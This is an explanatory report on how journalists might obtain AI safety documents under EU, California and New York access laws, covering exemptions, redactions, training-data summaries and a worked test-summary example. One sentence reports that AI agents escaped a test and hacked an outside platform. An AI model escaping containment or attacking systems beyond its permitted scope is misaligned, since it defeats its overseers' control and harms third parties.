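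Applicants do sometimes win on public interest. *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), covers a request for toy safety standards that the Commission had refused on commercial grounds. The Court of Justice set aside the earlier judgment in the Commission's favour, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reports. The Court found an overriding public interest because the standards formed part of EU law, and people need to be able to read the law. A Model Report isn't law, so the journalist would need a different argument. A general appeal to transparency will rarely be enough, so she would do better to explain, for example, that hospitals are using the model and need to know about a particular weakness to protect their patients.

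### Requests people have actually made

No published request for a Model Report, or for another developer's safety document held by the AI Office, has come to light. That doesn't prove that nobody has asked, because applicants don't have to publish their requests. The known requests about AI concern less sensitive material:

- The applicant in *AI Act presentation* (2025), on the public request site AsktheEU, received the AI Office's slides for a European Parliament working group on how the AI Act fits with other laws. The Commission had extended its deadline to 24 October 2025 because it needed to consult several departments.
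- Veale, in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, requested the submissions to a Commission consultation on general-purpose models. The site doesn't record whether he got them.
- A non-governmental organisation asked for documents about the original proposal for the AI Act. The Commission found 14, refused two and released only parts of some others, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024). The organisation complained, and the Ombudsman closed the case in November 2024 as settled by the Commission.

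These examples suggest that a journalist is more likely to get documents that officials wrote about their own work. Any minutes of a meeting with Tarnwick, for instance, might show whether the AI Office raised concerns before the model's release. The Commission could still redact them or claim that they belong to an investigation.

### Asking a national authority instead

A national authority may hold some of the same information if the AI Office shared it for an investigation of a product built on Tarnwick's model. Regulation 1049/2001 doesn't give the public a right to documents from national authorities, so the journalist would have to request it under that country's access law.

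National access laws differ considerably. Sweden's constitution gives everyone, including foreigners, a right to official documents, subject to exceptions in the country's secrecy legislation. Germany's federal access law allows an authority to release trade secrets only with the company's consent, even when disclosure would serve the public interest. Article 78 of the AI Act binds authorities in both countries, but its reference to "national law" may allow some of these differences to remain.

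If a document originated with the Commission, such as an AI Office memo about the model, the national authority must consult the Commission unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The authority can instead pass the request to the Commission. It is less certain that this rule covers the Model Report, because Tarnwick wrote it. The authority would still be wise to consult the AI Office, which knows why the report is sensitive.

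The journalist could also ask the Commission for a document it had received from a national authority. The member state's objection would then carry more weight than Tarnwick's. The Commission assesses a company's objections for itself, but if a member state relies on one of the exceptions in Article 4, the Commission checks only whether the state's reasons are plausible on their face.

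## Asking for the records under California and New York law

The journalist in Dublin could also ask the American agencies, because the California Public Records Act (CPRA) and New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) let anyone request state records, wherever they live and whatever their reason. Suppose that in May 2027 she asks Cal OES and DIGIT for Tarnwick's report on the incident of 1 March and its internal-use summary for the first quarter. Both agencies can withhold the incident report. Cal OES can also withhold the summary, but New York's legislators seem to have made a drafting mistake that gives her an argument for getting it from DIGIT.

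### Which reports are exempt

SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, exempts three kinds of report from the CPRA: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from covered employees. The RAISE Act's exemptions, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), cover incident reports, internal-use reports, and any report that DIGIT sends to another governmental entity.

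| Record | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report sent to the agency | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use summary | Exempt | Probably exempt, but the act cites the wrong section |
| Covered employee's report | Exempt | No such category |
| Report forwarded to another government body | No separate exemption | Exempt |
| Urgent warning to the police | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
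| Agency emails about a report | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
| Developer's disclosure statement | Does not exist | Ordinary rules |

The exemptions cover whole reports, so Cal OES can withhold all of Tarnwick's incident report, even the date, without showing that any sentence in it is a trade secret or would help an attacker. But Tarnwick can redact the framework it publishes only where necessary to protect an interest such as cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with another law. A harmless sentence that is public in the framework could therefore be exempt in the summary.

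Under the ordinary rules, both agencies would have to justify withholding each document, and often each passage. A California agency must show that an exemption applies or that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and it must release any nonexempt part it can reasonably separate. New York's FOIL exempts trade secrets, other business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. If only one sentence of a four-sentence incident report were exempt, the journalist would probably get the other three.

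Both states' exemptions for incident reports also seem to cover reports from the public, because the public and developers report incidents under the same section. If a hospital reported that a model had injured its patients, the journalist couldn't get the report from Cal OES, but the hospital could give her its own copy.

It is less clear how the law treats a report of an event that doesn't legally count as a critical safety incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state did not think this met SB 53's reporting threshold. If a company wrote to Cal OES about such an event anyway, the journalist could argue that the letter was not a report of a critical safety incident, so the ordinary rules applied.

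That argument may not last. Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If legislators widen the definition without changing the exemption, officials will learn about more incidents, but the new reports will also be exempt.

### California's reason for the exemption

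California's constitution requires legislators who limit public access to official records to state what interest the limit protects and why it needs protection. Section 6 of SB 53 does this in one sentence for all three kinds of report, on the ground that publishing them might endanger the public or hamper officials dealing with an incident. New York's constitution has no such requirement.

The finding doesn't mention trade secrets or protecting the identity of employees who report their company, although that protection would have been an obvious reason to keep their reports confidential. The exemption serves Tarnwick's commercial interests, but legislators did not use them to justify it.

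The journalist probably couldn't use this to get a harmless report, such as a two-paragraph summary from Tarnwick concluding that the risk was low. The exemption doesn't depend on whether a particular report is dangerous, and a court would probably accept a finding about these reports in general. The constitution is more useful to her in doubtful cases, such as a request for a document that resembles an exempt report but isn't one, because it requires courts to interpret limits on access narrowly.

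### How a request works in California

A California agency must first tell the requester whether it has the records and whether it will release them. The deadline has been ten calendar days, plus up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1821 (Pacheco)* (2026). Newsom has since signed that bill. The new limits are ten business days plus an extension of up to 14 business days, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026). They should apply from 1 January 2027, when ordinary bills signed in 2026 take effect, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce. Under the new limits, the journalist could wait nearly five weeks for a refusal.

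The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for press freedom, opposed the change. It argued in *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026) that agencies don't need extra time for this first answer because they don't have to produce any records at that stage.

The journalist may still learn something from the first answer. If Cal OES replies that it has Tarnwick's report on a March incident but is withholding it, she knows that Tarnwick reported a critical safety incident. SB 53 exempts the report from disclosure but doesn't expressly exempt the fact that it exists. With an internal-use summary, she would learn more if Cal OES had none, because Tarnwick must then have made no assessment, be on a slower schedule, or have broken the law.

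California has no internal appeal, so the journalist can take a refusal straight to court. The judge can read the disputed record in private, and the agency pays the journalist's legal costs if she wins. Court review is a good way to test a claim that an email contains trade secrets. It is much less useful for an incident report, because the judge would only need to confirm that the document is an incident report.

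### How a request works in New York

New York presumes that all records are open unless an exemption applies, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to FOIL. The New York State Senate's *§ 89. General provisions relating to access to records; certain cases* gives DIGIT five business days to release the record, refuse in writing, or acknowledge the request with an approximate date for its decision. If DIGIT agrees to release the record but can't do so within 20 business days of the acknowledgement, it must explain why and set a definite date.

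The journalist has 30 days to appeal a refusal to the head of the agency or a delegate, who must answer within ten business days. She can treat a missed deadline as a refusal. She can then go to court through an Article 78 proceeding, a New York procedure unrelated to Article 78 of the EU AI Act. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies.

If she substantially wins, the court must order the agency to pay her legal costs if it had no reasonable basis for refusing, and may do so if it missed a deadline. DIGIT would probably have a reasonable basis for withholding an internal-use summary even if a court later ordered its release, so she could get the document and still have to pay her lawyer.

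An agency sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. In *Abdur-Rashid v. New York City Police Department* (2018), New York's highest court allowed the police to respond this way to requests for records of surveillance of two men. DIGIT might try the same response to a request for an incident report, but its case would be weaker because no covert operation would be at stake.

### Whether the agency can release a report anyway

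An exemption lets an agency withhold a record but does not normally forbid the agency to release it. In *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), New York's highest court confirmed that agencies may choose to release records covered by FOIL's exemptions. California's courts take the same general approach to the CPRA.

Legislators can write a firmer rule than an exemption alone. Justia's *§ 194. Exemption from disclosure requirements* reproduces a New York statute under which the trade secrets of companies that ask a state department for help "shall be confidential and exempt from public disclosure". The RAISE Act and SB 53 only exempt the reports, though the laws' limits on staff access would make it hard to justify publishing an internal-use summary.

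Cal OES also couldn't give an exempt report to a trusted reporter and withhold it from others. Under the CPRA, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption for everyone. Sending the report to another government body that agrees to keep it confidential does not waive the exemption.

Suppose Cal OES decided to publish Tarnwick's incident report to warn the public. SB 53 gives Tarnwick no right to sue, but a California appeals court recognised a more general right in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). A teacher had sued to stop his school district from releasing records of an investigation into his conduct. The court held that people can sue to prevent a release only if the law prohibits it, and the teacher lost.

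Tarnwick would therefore need more than the exemption to stop the release. It might succeed if the report contained its training methods, because trade secret law could protect those, but it would probably fail if the report was merely embarrassing. SB 53 also doesn't require Cal OES to warn Tarnwick before releasing a report, so the company might find out too late to sue.

New York gives developers a clearer route, but they have to prepare for it. When Tarnwick submits a report, it can ask DIGIT in writing to protect particular information as a trade secret, giving its reasons. DIGIT must then keep that information apart from its other records. If someone requests it, or DIGIT itself wants to review the claim, the procedure is as follows:

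- DIGIT notifies Tarnwick, which has ten business days to explain why the information needs protection.
- DIGIT decides within seven business days.
- Tarnwick has seven business days to appeal within the agency, which has ten business days to answer.
- Tarnwick then has 15 days to go to court, where it must prove that it is entitled to the protection.

A company that doesn't mark a trade secret when it files the report can't use this procedure later, though it can request protection for critical infrastructure information at any time. The RAISE Act already exempts the whole report, but marking it gives Tarnwick notice and time to object if DIGIT considers releasing it voluntarily.

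### The wrong section number in the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act's exemption for internal-use reports contains the words "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send internal-use summaries to the state is in section 1422(2). The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* shows that section 1421 covers the frontier AI framework and the transparency report, which developers publish, and does not require them to send the state anything. The reference to section 1421 was in the bill that became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, and it is still in the New York State Senate's current text of section 1422.

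New York's drafters probably copied the exemption's cross-reference from California. SB 53 puts the duty to send summaries in its transparency section, so its exemption correctly refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section but left the exemption referring to the transparency section. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, repeats the reference without comment in its account of the RAISE Act.

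The journalist could argue that the exemption should be read literally. On that reading, section 1421 requires no internal-use reports, so the exemption doesn't cover them, and DIGIT must release Tarnwick's summary unless one of FOIL's ordinary exemptions applies. New York's courts interpret those exemptions narrowly and put the burden of proof on the agency. She could add that if legislators made a mistake, they should correct it themselves.

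DIGIT's simplest reply is that her reading gives this part of the exemption no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make a law pointless. The rest of section 1422 also shows that legislators wanted the summaries kept confidential. It requires DIGIT to let developers submit them "confidentially" and to restrict which staff may read them, which would make little sense if anyone could get a summary by sending an email. *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* helps DIGIT because the court said that a statute can create an exemption from FOIL without expressly saying so if legislators clearly intended to keep the records confidential.

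DIGIT could also argue that the reference is correct. The words "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" may describe the assessments rather than the report about them. Section 1421 requires Tarnwick to publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use. An assessment made under that framework is arguably made pursuant to section 1421, so a summary of it would be exempt. This reading has a gap, because developers must summarise "any assessment", including one made outside the framework, but it fits the words better than the journalist's reading does.

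DIGIT would probably win, and these arguments are stronger together than any is alone. If DIGIT lost, FOIL's exemptions for trade secrets and for threats to life or safety would still protect the most sensitive passages. The journalist would get a redacted summary, perhaps with Tarnwick's conclusions but not its methods. DIGIT or Tarnwick would have to justify each redaction, which a whole-report exemption is meant to avoid.

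The exemption for forwarded reports doesn't fully solve the problem either, even if DIGIT sends every summary to the state's Attorney General and then claims it. Section 1422 names "reports" of incidents and "summaries" of internal-use assessments separately when it says what DIGIT may forward, but it exempts only "any report transmitted". A reader as literal as the journalist would say this leaves out summaries.

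Legislators could fix the reference by changing one number. DIGIT can't safely fix it by regulation, because FOIL's exemption for records protected by other laws refers to statutes. Tarnwick's first quarterly summary will be due around the end of April 2027, so there is time to amend the law before anyone can request it. Until the reference is fixed, developers should mark the trade secrets in their summaries when filing.

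### Other records worth requesting

**Emails.** An email in which a Cal OES analyst writes that Tarnwick missed the incident for six days is not an incident report, so SB 53's exemption does not clearly cover it. The agency could remove anything the analyst copied from the report, since otherwise the exemption would be easy to get around. It could also cite an older CPRA exemption for complaints to, and investigations by, the Attorney General, Cal OES and the police. The journalist would have a better chance of getting emails about routine matters, such as how many people review the reports and how long each review takes.

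New York's ordinary exemption for internal communications lets agencies withhold opinions and advice, but not factual data or final decisions. Emails between DIGIT and Tarnwick are not internal, so this exemption wouldn't normally apply. If DIGIT wrote to Tarnwick that its summary was too vague, the journalist could reasonably expect to get the letter, perhaps with details of the summary removed.

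The journalist could ask DIGIT for a list of the dates on which each developer submitted an incident report. FOIL doesn't require an agency to create a new record, but DIGIT must extract data from its computer systems if it can do so with reasonable effort. DIGIT might object that the dates reveal part of an exempt report. She could answer that the state's portal, not the developer, records when a report arrives. FOIL also requires agencies, where practicable, to design their systems so that public information can be separated from the rest, which would be easiest while the portal is new.

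**Disclosure statements.** The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) has no records exemption for the statements in which developers name their owners and contacts. It keeps the contacts off the list that DIGIT must publish, but that rule does not cover FOIL requests. Even if DIGIT published only company names, the journalist could request Tarnwick's full statement, including every investor who held 5% or more in the previous five years. DIGIT could remove private contact details to protect privacy. Tarnwick would find it harder to prove that its investors' names were trade secrets, though it might have an argument if an investor had demanded secrecy.

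**Warnings to the police.** The exemption in Counsel Stack's copy of California's code covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so it doesn't cover a 24-hour warning of imminent danger sent only to a city's police. The older exemption for police investigations probably does. A fire department that received such a warning might have to rely on weaker grounds to withhold it.

**Reports from other employees.** SB 53's exemption for employee reports applies to covered employees, and the programmer on Tarnwick's product team is not one. If the programmer wrote to California's Attorney General, the older exemption for complaints should protect the letter. In New York, a report to DIGIT about a critical safety incident would be exempt whoever wrote it.

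### Copies in federal and legislative files

State exemptions do not bind federal agencies. If Cal OES sent Tarnwick's incident report to a federal cybersecurity agency, the journalist could request that copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency could withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, classified material, and some law enforcement records. The Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information can be confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if its release would not cause substantial competitive harm.

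Federal agencies also usually notify a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and the company can ask a court to stop the release. The journalist is therefore unlikely to get more from a federal agency than from a state one, but the federal agency does have to examine the report and release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

If the states later let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of state rules, the RAISE Act would exempt New York's copies of the federal reports from disclosure, and California might have no copies to request.

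SB 53 exempts reports from the CPRA, but the CPRA doesn't cover the California Legislature, which has its own Legislative Open Records Act. If Cal OES sent lawmakers an incident report, they would need an exemption in that act to withhold it. The act probably has one, since it protects records that other laws exempt, but Cal OES would be wise to confirm this before sending anything sensitive.

### Subpoenas

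An exemption from public records requests does not by itself prevent a court from ordering an agency to hand over a document. FOIL expressly provides that a refusal does not limit anyone's right to obtain the same record under the rules for civil or criminal cases, and the CPRA likewise preserves the rights of people involved in litigation.

Suppose Tarnwick's model injures a patient, who sues the company for negligence. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the patient sue over a violation of the act itself, but both leave existing legal remedies intact. The patient's lawyers could subpoena the incident report from Cal OES or DIGIT. The agency might object that it received the report in confidence and that the public interest requires secrecy. A judge would weigh that interest against the patient's need for the evidence, and could let the lawyers read the report on condition that they show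 it to nobody else.

The lawyers would usually get more by demanding documents from Tarnwick. The state may have a one-page incident report and a short summary, while Tarnwick has the incident log, the full internal-use assessment and the emails its engineers wrote at the time. Tarnwick could ask the judge to restrict who reads its trade secrets, but it couldn't refuse to produce the documents just because the state's copies were exempt from public records requests.

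A legislative committee with subpoena power could also demand reports. This could matter most for California's internal-use summaries, which SB 53 does not list among the documents Cal OES may pass to the Legislature. The CPRA exemption would be a poor reason to refuse, because it concerns requests from the public. Cal OES would have a better argument that it must restrict the summaries to people with a specific need to know. A committee investigating whether a particular company had concealed a danger could show such a need more easily than one curious about the industry in general. The committee could also offer to have only a few members read the summary, in private.

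## Writing and checking the public versions

Tarnwick's published documents may be all the journalist can read about its model. The company writes them and decides what to leave out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't provide for any official to check them before they go online, and the EU's AI Office may check them but doesn't have to.

| Public document | Who publishes it | What it covers | Must the company mark what it removes? |
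|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | All frontier developers | Basic facts about a model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Yes |
| Summary of training content (EU) | All providers of general-purpose models | Where the training data came from | No |
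| Summarised framework and Model Report (EU Code) | Signatories, under certain conditions | Risk results and safeguards in outline | No |

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capabilities the company treats as thresholds for catastrophic risk, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

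The two states word this duty differently. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A sentence such as "we consult experts when we set our thresholds" might be enough in California, but New York would probably require the company to give the thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices in implementing SB 53. Tarnwick will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's wording may in practice determine how detailed it is from January 2027.

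A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Suppose Tarnwick raises its threshold for biological risk on 1 April 2027 and releases its model on 10 April. It could wait until 1 May to publish the change, so for three weeks readers might compare the model's results with the old threshold. Neither act requires companies to keep old versions online, so saving a copy of each framework when it appears is useful.

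A small developer's transparency report can contain very little. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could therefore release a frontier model in California without publishing anything about whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

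Both states can penalise a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, except that New York's rises to $3 million after the first. Neither state penalises a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's DIGIT can consider new publication requirements, such as giving the number of participants in each test, which would be a very small burden on companies.

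### What the EU requires companies to publish

The AI Act itself requires model providers to publish only one document, a summary of training content, which does not cover safety tests. The summary's main purpose is to help people exercise their rights if their work or personal data went into a model. Companies must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers of open-source models must also publish the summary.

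The European Commission decided how much companies could keep secret when it wrote the template. A company must name large public datasets but can describe licensed data only in general terms. It gives the amount of text, images or other material by choosing one of three very broad ranges, and it doesn't have to reveal the exact mix. For data taken from the web, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it collected from them. (Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.)

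If Tarnwick collected text from two million domains, it would list 200,000 of them. A newspaper would probably find its domain on the list, but someone with a small cooking blog might not, even if Tarnwick had used every recipe on it. The Commission recommends that companies answer questions about unlisted domains, but doesn't require it.

This approach leaves less room for argument than a redaction rule because the company can't decide for itself that a required detail is too sensitive. Its drawback is that using the same template for every company means it can't require more from one whose data raises unusual concerns. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it if it hasn't, but will not check whether the company used particular books or pictures.

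Public information about safety comes from the Code of Practice's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards.

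Publication is useful for a new and unusually capable model even though the AI Office already has the full text, since outside scientists may spot a flawed test that officials missed. There is less reason to publish for a model that closely resembles older ones, and the Code doesn't require a signatory to publish a Model Report summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. Nor does it require a framework summary if all the signatory's models qualify.

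Signatories can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal "sensitive commercial information". That phrase seems broader than "trade secrets", the term in the American laws. It could cover a disappointing test result that would put off customers but reveal nothing about how the company built the model. Measure 10.2 doesn't require signatories to show where they removed something or why. If Tarnwick uses one public document for all three laws, it will have to follow the states' stricter rule on marking redactions.

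### How companies complied with the training-data rule

The training summaries are a useful test of how companies behave when the law requires them to publish a document but nobody can yet punish them for not doing so. Companies had to publish summaries for new models from August 2025, a year before the European Commission could impose fines.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and the French company Mistral released new models too. All three included short passages on training data in their usual documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an article from a digital policy group, found that none came close to the detail the template requires. Because nothing in these passages is visibly redacted, a reader who doesn't know the template might not notice that anything is missing. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate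 for training data transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. It also presents a method for judging summaries, with 242 checks covering whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether people can find and understand it. Readers can judge most of these qualities from the document alone, but correctness is much harder to judge because the company holds the evidence.

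More summaries were public by the time enforcement began in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39. Some of the increase may come from new models and better searching, but the approaching fines probably helped.

Many of the summaries were very hard to find. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on separate pages that the researchers found almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Companies are supposed to publish the summary alongside the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish "clearly and conspicuously", which should rule out this kind of placement, though neither act defines the phrase.

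The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models that the group thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some summaries were well hidden, so a few of the missing ones may exist.

The AI Office has since started to press companies on this through formal requests for information. One set of its first requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that had joined the talks but lacked a summary for one of its models may not have received a request.

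### What companies may redact in California and New York

Both states let a developer redact a published framework or transparency report where *necessary* to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer cannot redact information merely because it is embarrassing or because the developer promised a business partner to keep it secret. If Tarnwick signed a contract to keep an outside laboratory's findings secret, for example, it could redact them only where necessary for one of the permitted reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

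The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction as far as the reason for it allows. Suppose Tarnwick removes two paragraphs about who can reach its model's weights. It could write "two paragraphs on staff access to model weights, removed to protect cybersecurity" without helping anyone steal them. A single note on the first page that "some information has been removed for security and commercial reasons" would be harder to defend, because readers could not tell which reason applied to which redaction. A vaguer label is acceptable in the rare cases where a precise one could be dangerous, for instance by revealing that a certain server had a flaw.

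If a state's Attorney General thought a redaction was unnecessary, they could sue, arguing that the published document didn't comply with the law. They could then try to obtain the missing text as evidence, and the duty to keep it for five years would help. But they would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version alone.

The acts don't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, Tarnwick could destroy the redacted text in spring 2032. But as a signatory of the EU Code, it must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards until at least spring 2037, ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office could therefore ask for them again even if it had deleted its own copy of the Model Report, as Article 78 may require.

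The redaction rule has a larger gap because it applies when a company removes something from a document it publishes, whereas a summary leaves most things out from the start. Tarnwick can reduce its 120-page biology report to half a page without redacting a word, so it may not have to explain any of the omissions, even though the summary could reveal much less than one with several marked redactions.

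### Turning a test report into a public summary

An example shows how much a company can safely publish. Suppose Tarnwick's internal report on its biology tests contains this paragraph (the study and its numbers are invented):

> In January and February 2027, 60 biology graduates each spent two days planning a harmless laboratory task that calls for some of the same skills as making a weapon. Thirty used the model with its refusals switched off, and 30 used only the internet. Three specialists marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. Nine of the plans written with the model passed, as did six of those written without it. Our framework requires stronger safeguards if the model raises the pass rate by 15 percentage points. The model helped most with the step described in Appendix B, in response to the prompts in Appendix C.

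Most of this would be no use to an attacker. The sensitive parts are in the appendices, so Tarnwick could publish the following:

> We tested whether the model helps biology graduates plan a harmless laboratory task that calls for some of the same skills as making a weapon. Thirty people used the model with its refusals switched off, and 30 used only the internet. Specialists who did not know who had used the model passed 30% of the plans written with it and 20% of the others. The 10-point difference is below the 15-point threshold in our framework. An outside laboratory tested our safeguards separately and found one weakness, which we have fixed. [Removed for public safety: the step with which the model helped most, and our prompts.]

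The law might not require the bracketed note, since Tarnwick could have left the step and the prompts out of the summary. The note is still worth including because readers learn from it that the model helped more with one part of the task than with others.

Readers of this version can see that the method compares two groups, using markers who couldn't favour either. They can also compare the threshold with the framework, and they have enough numbers to see that Tarnwick's reassuring conclusion is shaky.

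With only 30 people in each group, chance could easily have changed the result. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates and $n$ is the size of each group, a standard estimate of the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21+0.16}{30}} \approx 0.22.$$

The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 12 points below zero to 32 points above it, so the model might give no help at all or twice as much as the threshold allows. Tarnwick would need about 570 people in each group to bring the top of that range below 15 points with the same pass rates. Few companies could run a test that large, so it might be better to lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty, or to apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

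Now suppose that Tarnwick had published this instead:

> We assessed the model's biological capabilities with expert input and found that it did not reach our threshold. [Details removed to protect public safety and trade secrets.]

Every word might be true, but readers could no longer see that the test was too small to support the conclusion. They also wouldn't know whether Tarnwick had switched off the model's refusals, compared it with anything, or told the specialists which plans came from which group. Hiding the number of participants doesn't seem necessary for public safety, and the number isn't much of a trade secret either.

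A company sometimes has a good reason to publish less. If the model had raised the pass rate from 20% to 70%, a criminal might learn from the exact figures that this model was worth stealing. Tarnwick could then announce that the model had crossed the threshold, describe the safeguards in outline and withhold the size of the effect. When a number is missing, though, it is hard for readers to tell whether the company withheld it because the model is dangerous or because the test was poor. A clear statement of whether the model crossed the threshold would remove much of the doubt.

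Even from the fuller version, an outsider can't tell whether the harmless task was a good substitute for the real one, or whether Tarnwick ran four other tests and left out the worst result. The AI Office, which has access to the whole report, could find out by asking for the test records.

### The regulators' annual reports

The states will also publish some information themselves, or at least send it to lawmakers. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. California's Attorney General must produce a similar report about disclosures from covered employees, starting on the same date. In New York, DIGIT's first incident report is due on 1 January 2028.

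No Cal OES report was due by August 2026, and none had appeared. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no filings at that time. The register has a space for a link to each report, so the public should be able to read the reports once Cal OES files them.

The reports will cover incidents that the agencies have *reviewed* since the previous report. Neither act sets a deadline for that review, so an incident reported in December could be missing from the January figures and appear a year later. A low number might mean that there were few incidents, that companies reported few of them, or that the agency had a backlog. Cal OES could show whether it had a backlog by also publishing the number of reports it received.

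DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES because its report must also include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law it recommends. It could therefore describe how companies redact their frameworks and assess whether their reasons are convincing.

Both agencies must leave out trade secrets and anything else a company could redact from its own documents. Keeping the companies anonymous will be harder because there are so few of them. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes its safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", and the American reports will cover much the same group. DIGIT's public list of large developers will name most of them.

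Suppose six companies could have reported incidents, and Cal OES counts one incident for the year. Someone who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing which company reported it. If four of the six tell reporters that they had no incidents, the chance rises to one in two. If a fifth does the same, readers can identify the last company even if it refuses to comment. With 600 companies, five denials would still leave 595 possibilities.

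The companies can work out even more. If the total is three and Tarnwick reported two of them, Tarnwick knows that one of its five rivals reported the third. A total of zero gives no anonymity, because it reveals that all six companies reported nothing.

More detailed figures make it easier to identify a company. Tarnwick's incident of March 2027 will probably be in both states' reports in January 2028. If California breaks its figures down by month and New York by type of incident, readers could combine the two and look for a company that had visible problems at the time. Statistical agencies often avoid this by withholding any count below about five or ten, but here that could leave the reports with no figures.

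The agencies could group several years together or use broad categories. They could also say less about individual events and more about what companies should learn from them, for example that monitoring software failed in a certain way and that a particular change prevents it. Where a company has already discussed an incident in public, the agency could ask for its consent to be named, since withholding the name would protect nobody.

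Small numbers could do more harm in the Attorney General's report, because an employer might use them to work out who made a disclosure. Suppose Tarnwick has five covered employees, two of whom work on biology. If the report mentions one disclosure about an AI company's biology tests, Tarnwick might suspect those two. SB 53 forbids the Attorney General from including information that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, so the first reports may have to give little more than a total.

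### A checklist for readers

These questions help in judging a public summary of a safety test. Several draw on the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which defines what makes a test rigorous.

- **Is the threshold there as well as the result?** Check that it matches the framework that applied when the company ran the test, and look for any later change.
- **How large was the test?** Look for the number of people, tasks or repeated runs, and for a margin of error. A difference of a few points in a small group may mean nothing.
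- **Which version of the model did the company test?** Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, so a test of dangerous capabilities should include a version without them. A test of the safeguards should use the version that customers get.
- **How far was the test from real life?** A good summary admits the differences, such as a time limit that a determined attacker wouldn't have.
- **How independent were the outside evaluators?** The Code counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend on the company financially or in other ways. "With expert input" could describe a single phone call.
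- **Could anyone else repeat the test?** If the method is too sensitive to publish, the company can still let an outside team repeat it and publish whether the results agreed.
- **Does each redaction have its own reason, and does the reason fit?** Trade secrecy is a plausible reason to hide a training method, but a poor one for hiding a pass rate.

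## What the public learned from regulators about the 2026 incidents

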